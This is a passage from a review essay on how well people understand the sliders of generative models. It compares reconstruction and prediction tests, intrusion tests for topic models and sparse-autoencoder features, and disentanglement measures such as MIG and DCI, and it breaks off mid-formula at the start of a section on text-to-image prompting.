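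Dang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both hid the distance from participants, but the results suggest that this isn't enough to prevent trial and error. People who can see two faces side by side can improve the match by eye, and Dang and colleagues' participants still learned by trial what plain sliders did. Participants in both studies asked for an undo or reset button, which would help someone working by trial and error, though anyone editing a picture might want one too. Hiding the distance would be more informative in a comparison of models. If it lowered scores mainly on the autoencoder, that would suggest that people depend on the distance where they lack understanding.

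Limiting the number of moves makes it harder to score well by trial and error. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* reports on tests in which students drew a map of which variables in a small system affected which, then had to bring the system to given values with at most four clicks on an "Apply" button. The researchers scored the map separately. A slider task needs such a button because a participant who sees the picture change as she drags a slider can search its whole range in one move. If the picture changes only when she clicks "Apply", four clicks are too few to test five sliders one at a time.

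A stricter version asks for the full setting and gives no feedback on the scored target. In the MultiFlux test described in *The Impact of Symmetry*, people first explore a fictitious machine with four controls and four displays. They then choose the setting of all the controls that would bring every display to zero in the next step, and the program doesn't show them that step. With a generative model, participants could explore freely, then see a target and set every slider without their own picture updating.

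Nobody can hill climb under these conditions, but passing the test then requires more than understanding. A participant may know that a slider controls size and still misjudge how far to move it. Scoring the direction and the distance separately, or accepting a looser match, would keep participants from failing for that reason.

Someone who knows nothing will first move a slider in the right direction about half the time. Fifteen people answering five questions each make 75 first moves. If those moves were independent, a success rate above roughly 61% would be distinguishable from guessing. Ross and colleagues recorded the direction of every movement, so they could compute this rate from their existing data.

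A move should be judged by whether it brought the slider closer to its correct setting, not whether it brought the output closer to the target. Suppose the dot's overlapping sliders are both wrong, with the level one 9 too high and the slanted one 10 too low. Correcting the level slider raises the dot's squared distance from the target from 19 to 100, so a good move looks like a mistake. This is another reason to be cautious about Douglas and Kirkpatrick's count of colour moves that ended closer to the target.

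Every question in the original task has a new target, but the targets all come from the same distribution. A harder test would have people practise on some combinations, such as large shapes on the left and small shapes on the right, and then present a new one, such as small shapes on the left. Someone who has learned separately what size and position do should cope with the change, while someone who has memorised which slider positions go with which pictures should not.

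How people practise may also affect what they learn. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* cites a finding by Vollmeyer and colleagues that people with narrow goals in a new environment learn less about its overall structure and are less likely to vary one thing at a time. Matching targets, which Ross and colleagues hoped would teach people what the controls mean, might therefore teach this less well than free exploration. An experiment could have half the participants practise by matching targets and half by exploring freely, then ask both groups for full settings without feedback.

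## Can people be asked to predict instead of reconstruct?

Prediction tests are the usual way to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a model will do in a new case. Their main attraction is that participants must commit to an answer before they see its result, so hill climbing doesn't work. Ross and colleagues note that such tests suit almost any kind of model and that a program can easily analyse the answers. But participants can take other shortcuts in these tests.

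With a generative model, people can make predictions in two directions. In forward prediction, the participant knows how a factor will change and predicts the output. In backward prediction, the participant sees an output and infers the factor's value.

### Guessing the value of one factor

Ross and colleagues compared reconstruction with a backward task, the single-factor prediction task. The program took a setting from held-out data and replaced one factor's value with one that was low (1st to 5th percentile for that factor), medium (48th to 52nd) or high (95th to 99th). The participant saw the resulting output, chose one of the three levels and then learned the correct answer. Each participant answered ten questions per model, two for each of five factors.

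Another part of the screen showed examples. In one version of the task, participants saw a group of eight outputs for each level. In the other, they saw five strips of seven outputs, with only the factor in question changing along each strip. They could ask for more examples in both versions. Fifteen crowdworkers did each version on each dataset, and everyone worked with all three models. Guessing would give a score of 0.33.

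| Dataset and examples | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth | p-value, autoencoder against ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, grouped | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| dSprites, strips | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Sinelines, grouped | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.003 |

None of these differences meets the strict corrected threshold of 0.00011. On Sinelines, people did better with the autoencoder than with the formula that produced the data. They also rated the autoencoder easier, at 4.5 out of 7 against 5.3 for the formula. But in the reconstruction task, other participants had done far better with the formula.

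Asking people whether they understood the factors didn't distinguish the two models either. On Sinelines with grouped examples, average agreement with the statement "The dial makes sense" was 3.73 out of 5 for both.

### Why the autoencoder came out ahead

The students who thought aloud had mostly stopped trying to understand the model. One first formed hypotheses about the factors but found them irrelevant to the decisions. Another matched each output directly to the examples, and a third described "blind trust" in visual matching. If a curve looks more like the "high" examples than the others, a participant can answer "high" without knowing what the factor does.

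This strategy worked well on the Sinelines autoencoder because its examples within the "low" and "high" groups varied little. An entangled factor can distort every curve similarly when it takes an extreme value. A participant who recognises that distortion will answer correctly, even if she can't predict what a small movement of the slider would do.

The ground-truth models had the opposite problem: some questions about them were almost impossible to answer. A full turn brings a shape back to where it started, so a low rotation near 0 and a high one near 2π look nearly the same. On dSprites, the medium value is close to half a turn, which also leaves squares and ellipses unchanged. All three levels therefore look almost alike for those two shapes, and only the heart, the dataset's third shape, clearly shows the difference between medium and the other two.

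Accuracy was close to 100% for some factors, such as shape, size and slope, but near 33% for others, especially rotation and phase. Someone who understood the dSprites model perfectly but had to guess on every rotation question would average (4 + 1/3)/5, or 87%.

On Sinelines, the frequency of a nearly flat wave is also hard to see, and a wave with a very low frequency looks like part of the straight line. Nearly flat waves are common. Half the waves have amplitudes below 0.69, so they are less than 1.4 units high from trough to crest, or under 6% of the range of the data.

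In all these cases, different settings produce nearly the same output, so even a well-informed participant can't work backwards to tell which setting was used. Forward prediction avoids this problem because each setting produces exactly one output. Someone who understands rotation can predict that half a turn will leave a square unchanged. Reconstruction avoids it too, since any setting that produces a matching output counts as correct.

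The layout of the examples also affected accuracy. With strips, people struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position but judged its vertical position almost perfectly. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the strips running horizontally, so that the shape moved in the same direction as the sequence of pictures. With grouped examples, accuracy on both positions fell between these two levels. Strips were also harder to learn from. The researchers excluded 29% of recruits for wrong answers to the practice questions in that version, compared with 9% for grouped examples.

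### Finding the word that does not belong

Researchers have also used prediction tests on topic models, which are generative models of text. Their latent factors are topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each document mixes several topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) developed two tests of whether the topics make sense to people.

In word intrusion, the participant sees a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" because the other words are all animals. If the topic has no clear theme, they have to guess and have a one in six chance of being right. The task is close to forward prediction because the participant judges which words the topic would produce.

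In a topic intrusion task, the participant works backward from a document to its topics. She sees the document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the highest probability for that document, and she has to identify the fourth, which doesn't belong.

Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight crowdworkers answered each question. The correlated topic model usually did best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but its topics did worst in the human tests. This may be partly a problem with the word test, because the correlated model finds topics that tend to occur together, and an intruder word from a closely related topic may be hard to spot.

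Wrong answers can also be informative. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. They were wrong because the model had put "taxis" in the topic, so the topic got a low score, but their agreement shows which word didn't fit.

The score for topic intrusion has a more serious flaw. If θ is the weight that the model gives a topic in the document, each answer scores

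log θ(true intruder) − log θ(chosen topic),

and the final score is the average over participants. The best possible score is zero. If the true intruder has a weight of 0.01 and a participant picks a topic with a weight of 0.4, her answer scores −3.7. But suppose a model gives every topic nearly the same weight. The difference is then about zero whichever topic she picks, so the model gets an almost perfect score for saying nothing about the document. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) identifies this flaw in a comparison of five topic models.

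### Replacing people with a formula

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers of topic models turned to automatic measures of coherence. The standard one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), checks how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. For two words v and w, it is

log[P(v, w) / (P(v)P(w))] / (−log P(v, w)),

where P(v, w) is the probability that both words appear within the same short stretch of text. The result is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together.

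Hoyle, Goel and colleagues examined 40 papers on neural topic models in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) and found that none had used human evaluation. They compared three models using the automatic measure NPMI, word intrusion and direct ratings of topics, with at least 15 crowdworkers per topic. One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI and also did better on word intrusion, but an older, non-neural model received higher ratings. In simulations based on these data, when people's scores showed no significant difference, even the best automatic measures showed one about a fifth of the time.

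One reason is that two rare technical words can get the maximum NPMI even if few readers know them. Workers said they were familiar with the words over 90% of the time for the other two models, but only 70% of the time for the model with the highest NPMI.

The intrusion test can also give a sensible topic a low score. One topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker", which makes sense to anyone who has read its property listings. But 23% of workers found the intruder, close to the 17% expected from guessing. A low score may therefore mean that participants don't know the subject, which matters if the model is meant for doctors or historians. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) has people do the word intrusion test on a specialised collection of texts, and adds a task that tests whether they can tell a model's topics apart.

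### Predicting what activates a unit

Researchers have run similar tests on networks that recognise objects in photographs. A unit in such a network responds strongly to some images and weakly to others, and the strength of its response is its activation. Much as with a latent factor, the question is whether people can learn what one internal number stands for, though these networks aren't generative.

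In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a unit more. People also saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated the same unit, which were either other photographs or synthetic images optimised by a program. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have learned something about the unit from the references.

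That control mattered more in the next experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66–67% with other kinds, and 60% with none. So more than half of their improvement over guessing required no information about the unit.

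Simple rules do about as well. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object is 63% accurate, and so is choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. Without the no-reference group, 67% accuracy would have looked like moderate understanding of the unit.

Scores also depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine, and newer networks trained on more data did no better than one almost a decade older.

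The two photographs in each question were the most and least activating in a very large collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance. The units that people found easiest with the most extreme photographs weren't reliably the easiest with the less extreme ones.

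The single-factor task has the same weakness, because its "low" and "high" values come from the outer 5% of each factor's range. People may recognise those extremes without knowing what the slider does between them, where most users would spend their time.

### Tests that a rule can pass without reading

A newer version of the intrusion test comes from work on large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people and language models could find the text that did not activate a feature among texts that did. As with image units, the task was easiest with examples that activated the feature most strongly.

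This test doesn't require anyone to describe the feature. In more common methods, one language model writes an explanation of the feature, and another uses it to predict which texts will activate the feature. Across 56 features, people's accuracy at finding intruders had a correlation of 0.50 with a score from one of these automatic methods. The two measures agree somewhat, but the automatic score is a poor substitute for testing people on a particular feature.

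The automatic scores can also be high for the wrong reason. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a test in which a language model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. The program that built the test cut each activating passage to 17 tokens (words or parts of words), with the strongest activation at the ninth, in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right without using the explanation, and does better than the language models.

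This is the automated equivalent of matching curves to examples. One remedy is to have the predictor produce new cases. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the researchers then measure whether each text has the predicted effect. With a generative model, people could, for instance, sketch the picture they expect from a setting before they see it.

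### Predicting the effect of a direction in an image model

Forward prediction would be a natural test for the sliders that researchers now build for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *SliderSpace* (2025) describes a method that finds the main ways a model's images for one prompt vary and turns each into a slider. Its user studies compared how diverse and useful the resulting images were. *ELROND* (2026) describes another way to find such variations, and its participants judged usefulness, diversity and creativity.

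These are reasonable questions to ask about a creative tool, but people can answer them without being able to predict what a slider will do. *ELROND* also measured how much its directions changed an image, using the DreamSim metric. For pictures of cats, the average change was 0.230, compared with 0.068 for random directions of the same length. This shows that the directions have a real effect, but not that anyone can say what it is. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that several methods for discovering directions still require someone to inspect the images and decide what each direction means.

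In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing individual factors. They rearranged a model's internal description of images so that each number corresponded to a concept such as "dog" or "wooden". Participants saw an image with six suggested concepts, three from the new method and three from an older one, and selected the relevant ones. They selected more of the new method's concepts. However, people can match "dog" to a picture of a dog without knowing what the number does, so the study measured how well the labels fit the image, not whether people could predict the effect of changing a number.

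A prediction test could use the same kinds of direction. Participants would see how a slider changes a few images, then look at a new image and choose which of two pictures the slider would turn it into. The wrong picture should come from another slider with an equally large effect, so that participants can't simply choose the bigger change. A group that never saw the examples would show how often people choose correctly without knowing what the slider does.

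### Prediction compared with reconstruction

| | Forward prediction | Backward prediction | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant sees | a factor's setting or a planned change | an output | a target and working controls |
| Participant gives | the resulting output | the factor's setting | settings that match the target |
| Success by guessing | 1 in 2 with two options | 1 in 3 in the single-factor task | rare if outputs vary widely |
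| Main shortcut | matching the options to examples | matching the output to examples | hill climbing |
| Feedback | after the answer, or none | after the answer, or none | continuous |
| If several settings give the same output | the question still has one answer | the answer may be impossible to infer | any of the settings counts |

Guessing is a bigger problem in prediction tests than in reconstruction tests, but its effect is easy to calculate. About one in 13 people who guessed on all ten questions of the single-factor task would get at least six right, and six is roughly the average score for the dSprites autoencoder. One person's score is therefore weak evidence, and an average over 15 people is much more informative. Matching is harder to correct for because its success rate depends on the examples. Researchers could remove the examples before asking the questions, or ask about starting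 outputs that look quite different from the examples.

Prediction tests can also be quicker. On the artificial data, the single-factor sessions took 13 minutes on average for ten questions per model, compared with 18 minutes for five reconstruction questions per model. But each single-factor question covers only one factor, so the test doesn't show whether people can combine sliders.

The single-factor results are good evidence against using that task to rank models, but much weaker evidence against prediction in general. Ross and colleagues deliberately built the task to break the design principles behind reconstruction, and it also ran backward and used extreme values. Because the task differed from reconstruction in so many ways, the comparison can't show which differences caused the poor result, although the scores for rotation and phase suggest that ambiguous questions were a large part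 of the problem.

Intrusion and forced-choice tests have found differences between models and between kinds of explanation. But none of these studies included a model known in advance to be easier to understand, so their results don't show that prediction would have ranked the autoencoder and the ground-truth model correctly.

A fairer trial would repeat the single-factor comparison without the impossible questions. For each question, a program could change only the hidden factor and check whether another level gives nearly the same output. Researchers would drop every question where one does, for all the models, and add a forward version of the task with the same people and networks. If the autoencoder still did better in both directions, the case against prediction would be much stronger.

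## Do the scores agree with disentanglement measures and with performance on other tasks?

Ross and colleagues trusted reconstruction over the single-factor task because its scores matched the ranking they had assumed. The case for reconstruction would be stronger if its scores also agreed with a separate measure. One such measure is how disentangled a model's factors are, which can be computed without participants. Another is how well people do at a practical task when they use the model.

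### How to compute disentanglement

Ross and colleagues computed two common measures for their artificial datasets, the mutual information gap (MIG) and the disentanglement score from DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Both compare a model's latent factors z₁, z₂, … with the true factors f₁, …, f_K that produced the data.

MIG takes each true factor in turn and compares the two latent factors that carry the most information about it:

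MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_best; f_k) − I(z_next; f_k)] / H(f_k).

H(f_k) is the uncertainty about the true factor f_k before the latent factors are known, and the mutual information I(z; f_k) is how much of that uncertainty knowing z removes. MIG is high when knowing one latent factor removes nearly all the uncertainty about a true factor and knowing any other removes little.

DCI takes each latent factor in turn. A program learns to predict every true factor from the latent factors and reports how important latent factor i was for predicting true factor k. Dividing each importance by the total for latent factor i gives shares p_ik that add up to 1. The score is

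D_i = 1 + Σ_k p_ik log_K p_ik, and DCI = Σ_i ρ_i D_i.

D_i is 1 if latent factor i helps to predict only one true factor, and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. The weight ρ_i is the latent factor's share of the total importance, so factors that contribute little to the predictions have little effect on the overall score.

If a shape is equally likely to be at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right, its horizontal and vertical positions each carry one bit of uncertainty. The table compares three sets of controls.

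| Controls | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| One slider for left–right, one for up–down | 1 | 1 |
| Two diagonal sliders | 0 | 0 |
| One slider with four stops, one for each position, and an idle slider | 1 | 0 |

A diagonal slider reveals both properties when it is at either end and neither when it is in the middle. It is in the middle half the time, so it gives half a bit of information about each property. The other diagonal slider gives the same amount, so the gap is zero. DCI is also zero because each slider is equally important for predicting both properties.

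MIG and DCI give opposite scores to the slider with four stops. MIG is 1 because no other slider carries any information about the position, but DCI is 0 because this slider mixes both properties equally. A person could easily search four stops, but with ten positions in each direction there would be 100 stops to learn.

MIG also ignores the order of a slider's settings. A size slider that went from medium to tiny to huge to small would keep a perfect MIG, though most people would find it confusing. Marconato and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an interpretable factor by requiring the factor to rise or fall steadily, on average, with the concept a person has in mind.

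Researchers can't compute either formula for handwritten digits or patient records because both require the true factors. A test with people would be most useful for these kinds of data.

### Agreement on six models

Ross and colleagues' artificial datasets allow a direct comparison between the computed measures and people's scores.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
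|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.93 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.20 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.20 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.87 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 |

Within each dataset, all four columns put the models in the same order. Only the order of the autoencoder and the VAE was in question, because the ground-truth models score 1.00 on DCI by construction and nobody doubted that people would do best with them. If completion rate were otherwise unrelated to DCI, the two would agree on that order in both datasets one time in four. Counting all three models would lower the chance to one in 36 (one in six for each dataset), but would overstate the evidence. Error AUC agrees with DCI on only one of the two datasets,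 since the dSprites VAE did slightly worse on it than the autoencoder.

The two VAEs have the same DCI of 0.40, yet people rated one much harder than the other (6.20 versus 4.07). The datasets may differ in difficulty, so a fairer comparison places each VAE on a scale from the autoencoder's score (0%) to the ground-truth model's (100%). By DCI, the VAE is at 30% on dSprites and 24% on Sinelines. By completion rate, it is at about 60% on both, and by rated difficulty, it is at 27% on dSprites but 96% on Sinelines. The two VAEs are therefore similar by DCI and completion rate, but not by rated difficulty.

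DCI averages over sliders, which may explain the mismatch. Two models can have the same average even if one mixes together the properties that people care about most, as the dSprites VAE may have done with its diagonal position sliders.

### Disagreement among the computed measures

It matters which computed measure researchers compare with people's scores, because the measures can disagree. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) examined five of them and constructed cases in which four gave misleading results. In one case, three latent factors were each a nearly even blend of three true factors, yet a popular measure called FactorVAE gave a perfect score. Only MIG consistently rewarded the property it was designed to measure, which is having one latent factor for each true factor, and penalised its absence. However, the slider with four stops also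 has this property.

Their DCI examples are relevant to slider tests. Suppose a model has 11 sliders, and each has 80% of its importance on one property and 2% on each of the other ten. Its DCI score is only 0.6. If each slider instead had the remaining 20% on one other property, the same formula would give 0.79. Yet a person would probably find ten faint side effects easier to ignore than a single visible one.

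In another case, one slider controls one of two properties perfectly and the other slider captures almost nothing. DCI is still 0.957, because the weights nearly remove the weak slider from the average. People would probably score well on a reconstruction test too, because its targets come from the model and would hardly vary in the property that the model failed to learn. Agreement between DCI and people's scores therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned both properties.

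*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) reports that most measures correlate on simple datasets but not on more realistic ones. Even measures that correlate can select different models as the best. One reason is that they measure different properties. DCI's disentanglement score concerns modularity (each latent factor reflects only one true factor), while MIG concerns compactness (each true factor takes up as few latent factors as possible).

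Carbonneau and colleagues note that compactness can be undesirable. If one number represents an angle, it jumps from 2π back to 0 after a full turn, whereas the angle's sine and cosine change smoothly, so a network may work better with those two numbers. A person using sliders would probably prefer one number, because setting an angle through its sine and cosine means coordinating two sliders. A measure suited to choosing inputs for a network may therefore be a poor guide to what people can operate.

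Measures of disentanglement for video and other sequences also disagree. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on up to ten measures. A method called SKD came first in a test that swapped the changing or unchanging parts of two sequences and checked whether the right attributes transferred. It came last on DCI modularity, with an average of 0.14. These results are compatible because a model can separate a person's appearance from their movements and still mix hair colour with skin tone.

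### When nobody knows the true factors

Researchers who work with real data have to construct the true factors or do without them. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) constructed them to study models that recommend films, books, music and businesses. On three of their four datasets, they grouped the 100 most popular tags into 20 clusters. They counted a cluster as a true factor of a user if at least half of the user's items belonged to it.

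Researchers found correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between DCI, a measure of disentanglement, and a measure of interpretability, but they didn't test any people. For both measures, they trained classifiers to predict the constructed factors from the model's latent factors. DCI checks whether each latent factor matters for only one classifier. The interpretability measure uses LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, to check whether different classifiers rely on different latent factors. Because the two measures check nearly the same property of the same classifiers, a strong correlation between them is little evidence for the link between disentanglement and human understanding that slider tests are meant to establish.

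Dervishaj and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and recommendation quality. On a dataset of Amazon CD purchases, a simple method called PureSVD had the highest disentanglement score of the five models they compared, but it scored only 0.029 for recommendation quality, while the best model scored 0.162.

They also tried to reproduce disentanglement scores from an earlier study and got values up to 78% lower. For one model on a dataset of children's books, they got 0.11 instead of 0.48. This may be partly because they had to decide for themselves which bookshelves to merge or drop when constructing the true factors. Disentanglement scores for real data may therefore depend heavily on such decisions.

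Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose an index that needs no true factors. In one version, a program moves one latent factor at a time and records how much each feature of the output varies, such as each pixel of an image. If A_1j and A_2j are the variations that two latent factors cause in feature j, their separation is

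Σ_j |A_1j − A_2j| / Σ_j (A_1j + A_2j).

The index gives each pair of factors a score, which is 1 if the two factors affect entirely different features and 0 if they affect the same features equally. It averages these scores over all pairs, giving more weight to factors with larger effects. It then lowers the result if the factors leave many features unaffected or if one factor dominates.

This makes sense for a table in which each column has its own meaning, but it can give clear controls low scores. Changing a line's slope or intercept moves nearly every point on the line. If t starts at 0 and the two sliders cause equal variation overall, their separation is only about 0.38. Horizontal and vertical position sliders also change many of the same pixels. This overlap may partly explain why the best model that Lang and colleagues tested reached only 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on faces.

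Lang and colleagues checked the index against two older measures on artificial tables with known factors, but not against people. The results mostly agreed. On the smaller dataset, however, one of the older measures ranked a model called the beta-VAE above another called DIP-VAE-I, while the version of the index based on moving the factors ranked them the other way round. That version gave the beta-VAE 0.37, while the other version, which uses regression to estimate which features go with which latent factor, gave it 0.91. The researchers describe the index as a proxy that does not establish causes.

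A vision-language model could also supply the missing factors. Barami and colleagues used one to list the properties that varied across unlabelled videos of people talking, and then to label each video. On 100 test samples, its labels matched human annotations 100% of the time for sex but only 63% of the time for shirt colour. Such labels could make it possible to compute DCI for realistic pictures. But they would only describe what is in a picture, so they wouldn't show whether a person can work out what a slider does.

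Nobody appears to have compared any of these measures with reconstruction scores on more than a handful of models. The comparison would be fairly cheap. With 30 models of varying quality trained on dSprites, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, provided each model's score was reasonably precise. If 15 people tried each model and each person tried three, the study would need 150 participants and cost $900 plus fees at the $6 per person that Ross and colleagues paid.

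### A proxy task and a real decision

Even perfect agreement with DCI would not show that a model is useful to anyone. A proxy task is a simplified stand-in for the use researchers ultimately care about. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results on one kind of proxy task carry over to decisions people make with an AI's help.

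Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates that it considered similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind in each half of the session.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They knew the true fat content, so they only had to reason about the AI. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

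| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. In the decision task, people were better at overruling a wrong recommendation when the AI showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01), yet most of them preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. Neither proxy accuracy nor these preferences would have identified the explanation that helped people more when the AI was wrong.

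Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but their evidence on accuracy is narrower than their paper's title suggests. Overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly between the explanations. A difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, which happened about three times per person for each kind of explanation. The proxy task results did not show this difference, but they did not show the opposite either. Only the preferences reversed between the tasks, and the tasks had different participants, who were paid $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision task.

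The researchers' explanation is that a proxy task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. They saw a possible sign of this when 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Among people who worked silently, 37% did, and if that were the true share, eight or more out of 11 would prefer them only about 2% of the time. But most of the 11 were graduate students, so the difference may be due to who took part rather than to thinking aloud. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the students' comments in the slider studies, which were also made while thinking aloud.

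### Should understanding predict performance?

Ross and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this study, chose not to validate their task against performance on a later task. They argued that such performance has no explicit correspondence to understanding, and that researchers seldom have access to the real task that motivates their work. A laboratory version of that task is another proxy, so the comparison shows only whether one proxy predicts another.

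The nutrition study supports both points. People with no help were right 46% of the time, and people who saw recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time. Recommendations alone therefore raised accuracy by 22 percentage points without teaching people anything about how the AI worked. Explanations added only another six points. Buçinca and colleagues call this the "actual" task, but crowdworkers were judging photographs with a simulated AI, and their answers didn't affect anyone's diet.

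But this reply doesn't solve the problem, because some proxies are much closer to real use than others. Deciding about a meal is closer than predicting an AI's verdict when the answer is already on the screen. Ross and colleagues also accept that better performance on real tasks is the ultimate reason for studying interpretability. If scores on a test of understanding didn't predict performance on anything people want to do, there would be little reason to use them to choose a model. Ross and colleagues checked their test against a known difference in interpretability, but that doesn't show whether the test is useful.

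How much the attention problem matters depends on who will use the model. The reconstruction task forces people to engage with the model, which makes them more like a scientist who has chosen to explore a model of her data, the use Ross and colleagues had in mind. A busy doctor, by contrast, can accept a recommendation without reading the reasons.

Researchers could test that use by planting a difference in the data. They might create two groups of Sinelines curves that differ only in frequency, and ask people to find the difference using a model's sliders. The researchers would know the right answer, and participants would be learning about the data as well as the model. If people found the difference more often with the models that had high completion rates, the reconstruction score would have predicted how well a model helps people find differences in data. Nobody appears to have run such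 a test.

### What even a valid score leaves open

Even if a high reconstruction score reliably showed that people understood what the sliders do, it would give no information about how the network computes its outputs. The task depends only on the function g that turns settings into outputs. If a short formula and a deep network produced the same curves at every setting, equally fast, they would therefore get the same scores. Someone who needs to find a fault inside the network, or to predict what it will do beyond the range of the sliders, needs other evidence.

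The score also would not show that the factors correspond to causes in the world. Suppose one hospital treats older patients and has a scanner that produces brighter images. A model trained on scans from several hospitals might learn a single factor that makes a scan look both older and brighter. People could learn to use the slider for this factor and match every target, but they would be wrong to conclude that ageing brightens tissue. The slider changes the model's image, and a real patient's scan may not change in the same way as the patient ages.

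Cleanly separated controls can even conflict with what people know about causes. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a user who knows that heating metal changes its colour would expect a temperature slider to change the colour too. A fully disentangled model with separate sliders for temperature and colour could show white-hot metal as grey. The model might be very easy to operate, even though its temperature slider would not reproduce the effect of heat on colour.

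A scientist may want to read the factors of real examples as well as move sliders. If people have named a factor "size", she might record its value for every image and treat it as a measurement of size. This is valid only if the encoder puts nothing but size into the factor. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned to represent the shape and size of dSprites shapes, all placed in the centre of the image. When the shapes later appeared near the corners, a classifier could use the "shape" and "size" values to predict their position better than chance. Researchers call this "concept leakage". The reconstruction task uses only the decoder once a question starts, so it can't detect leakage in the encoder.

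Two people may also succeed with the same slider while understanding it differently. Marconato and colleagues point out that a colour-blind observer may be unable to distinguish some of the properties that produced an image. If a slider changes both hue and lightness, one participant may call it "colour" and another "brightness", and both may match the target. The difference would matter if one of them wrote a report for the other.

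Researchers could test whether the sliders mean the same thing to different people by having one group label them and giving the labels to people who have never seen the model. If those people moved the right slider in the right direction more often than people without labels, the labels would have conveyed information about the sliders.

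## Does the test carry over to text-to-image and language models?

In the slider studies, participants changed a model's latent factors directly. Most people who use a text-to-image or language model never see its latent factors. They type a prompt, which is a description or instruction in ordinary words that the model turns into an output.

We can write a text-to-image model as x = g(p, s), where p is the prompt and s is the seed, a number that determines the random noise the model turns into an image. The participant chooses p, and the program usually picks a new s for every attempt. She can't explore all possible prompts as she could explore five sliders, because there are endlessly many. She also can't change one property and keep the others fixed, because a new seed may rearrange the whole image. Even the prompt that produced the target will usually produce a different image.

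Researchers have nevertheless used reconstruction with such models. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) describes an early version, a game in which players write prompts to steer an image model towards a fixed target image.

### What a model can make and what people can get from it

If a person fails to get the picture she wants, the model may be unable to draw it, or she may be unable to find a prompt that makes the model draw it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two problems. Let r(x) be how much a user values an output x, X the set of all possible outputs, S the set of outputs that the model can produce, and h the output that the user ends up with. Her total shortfall is

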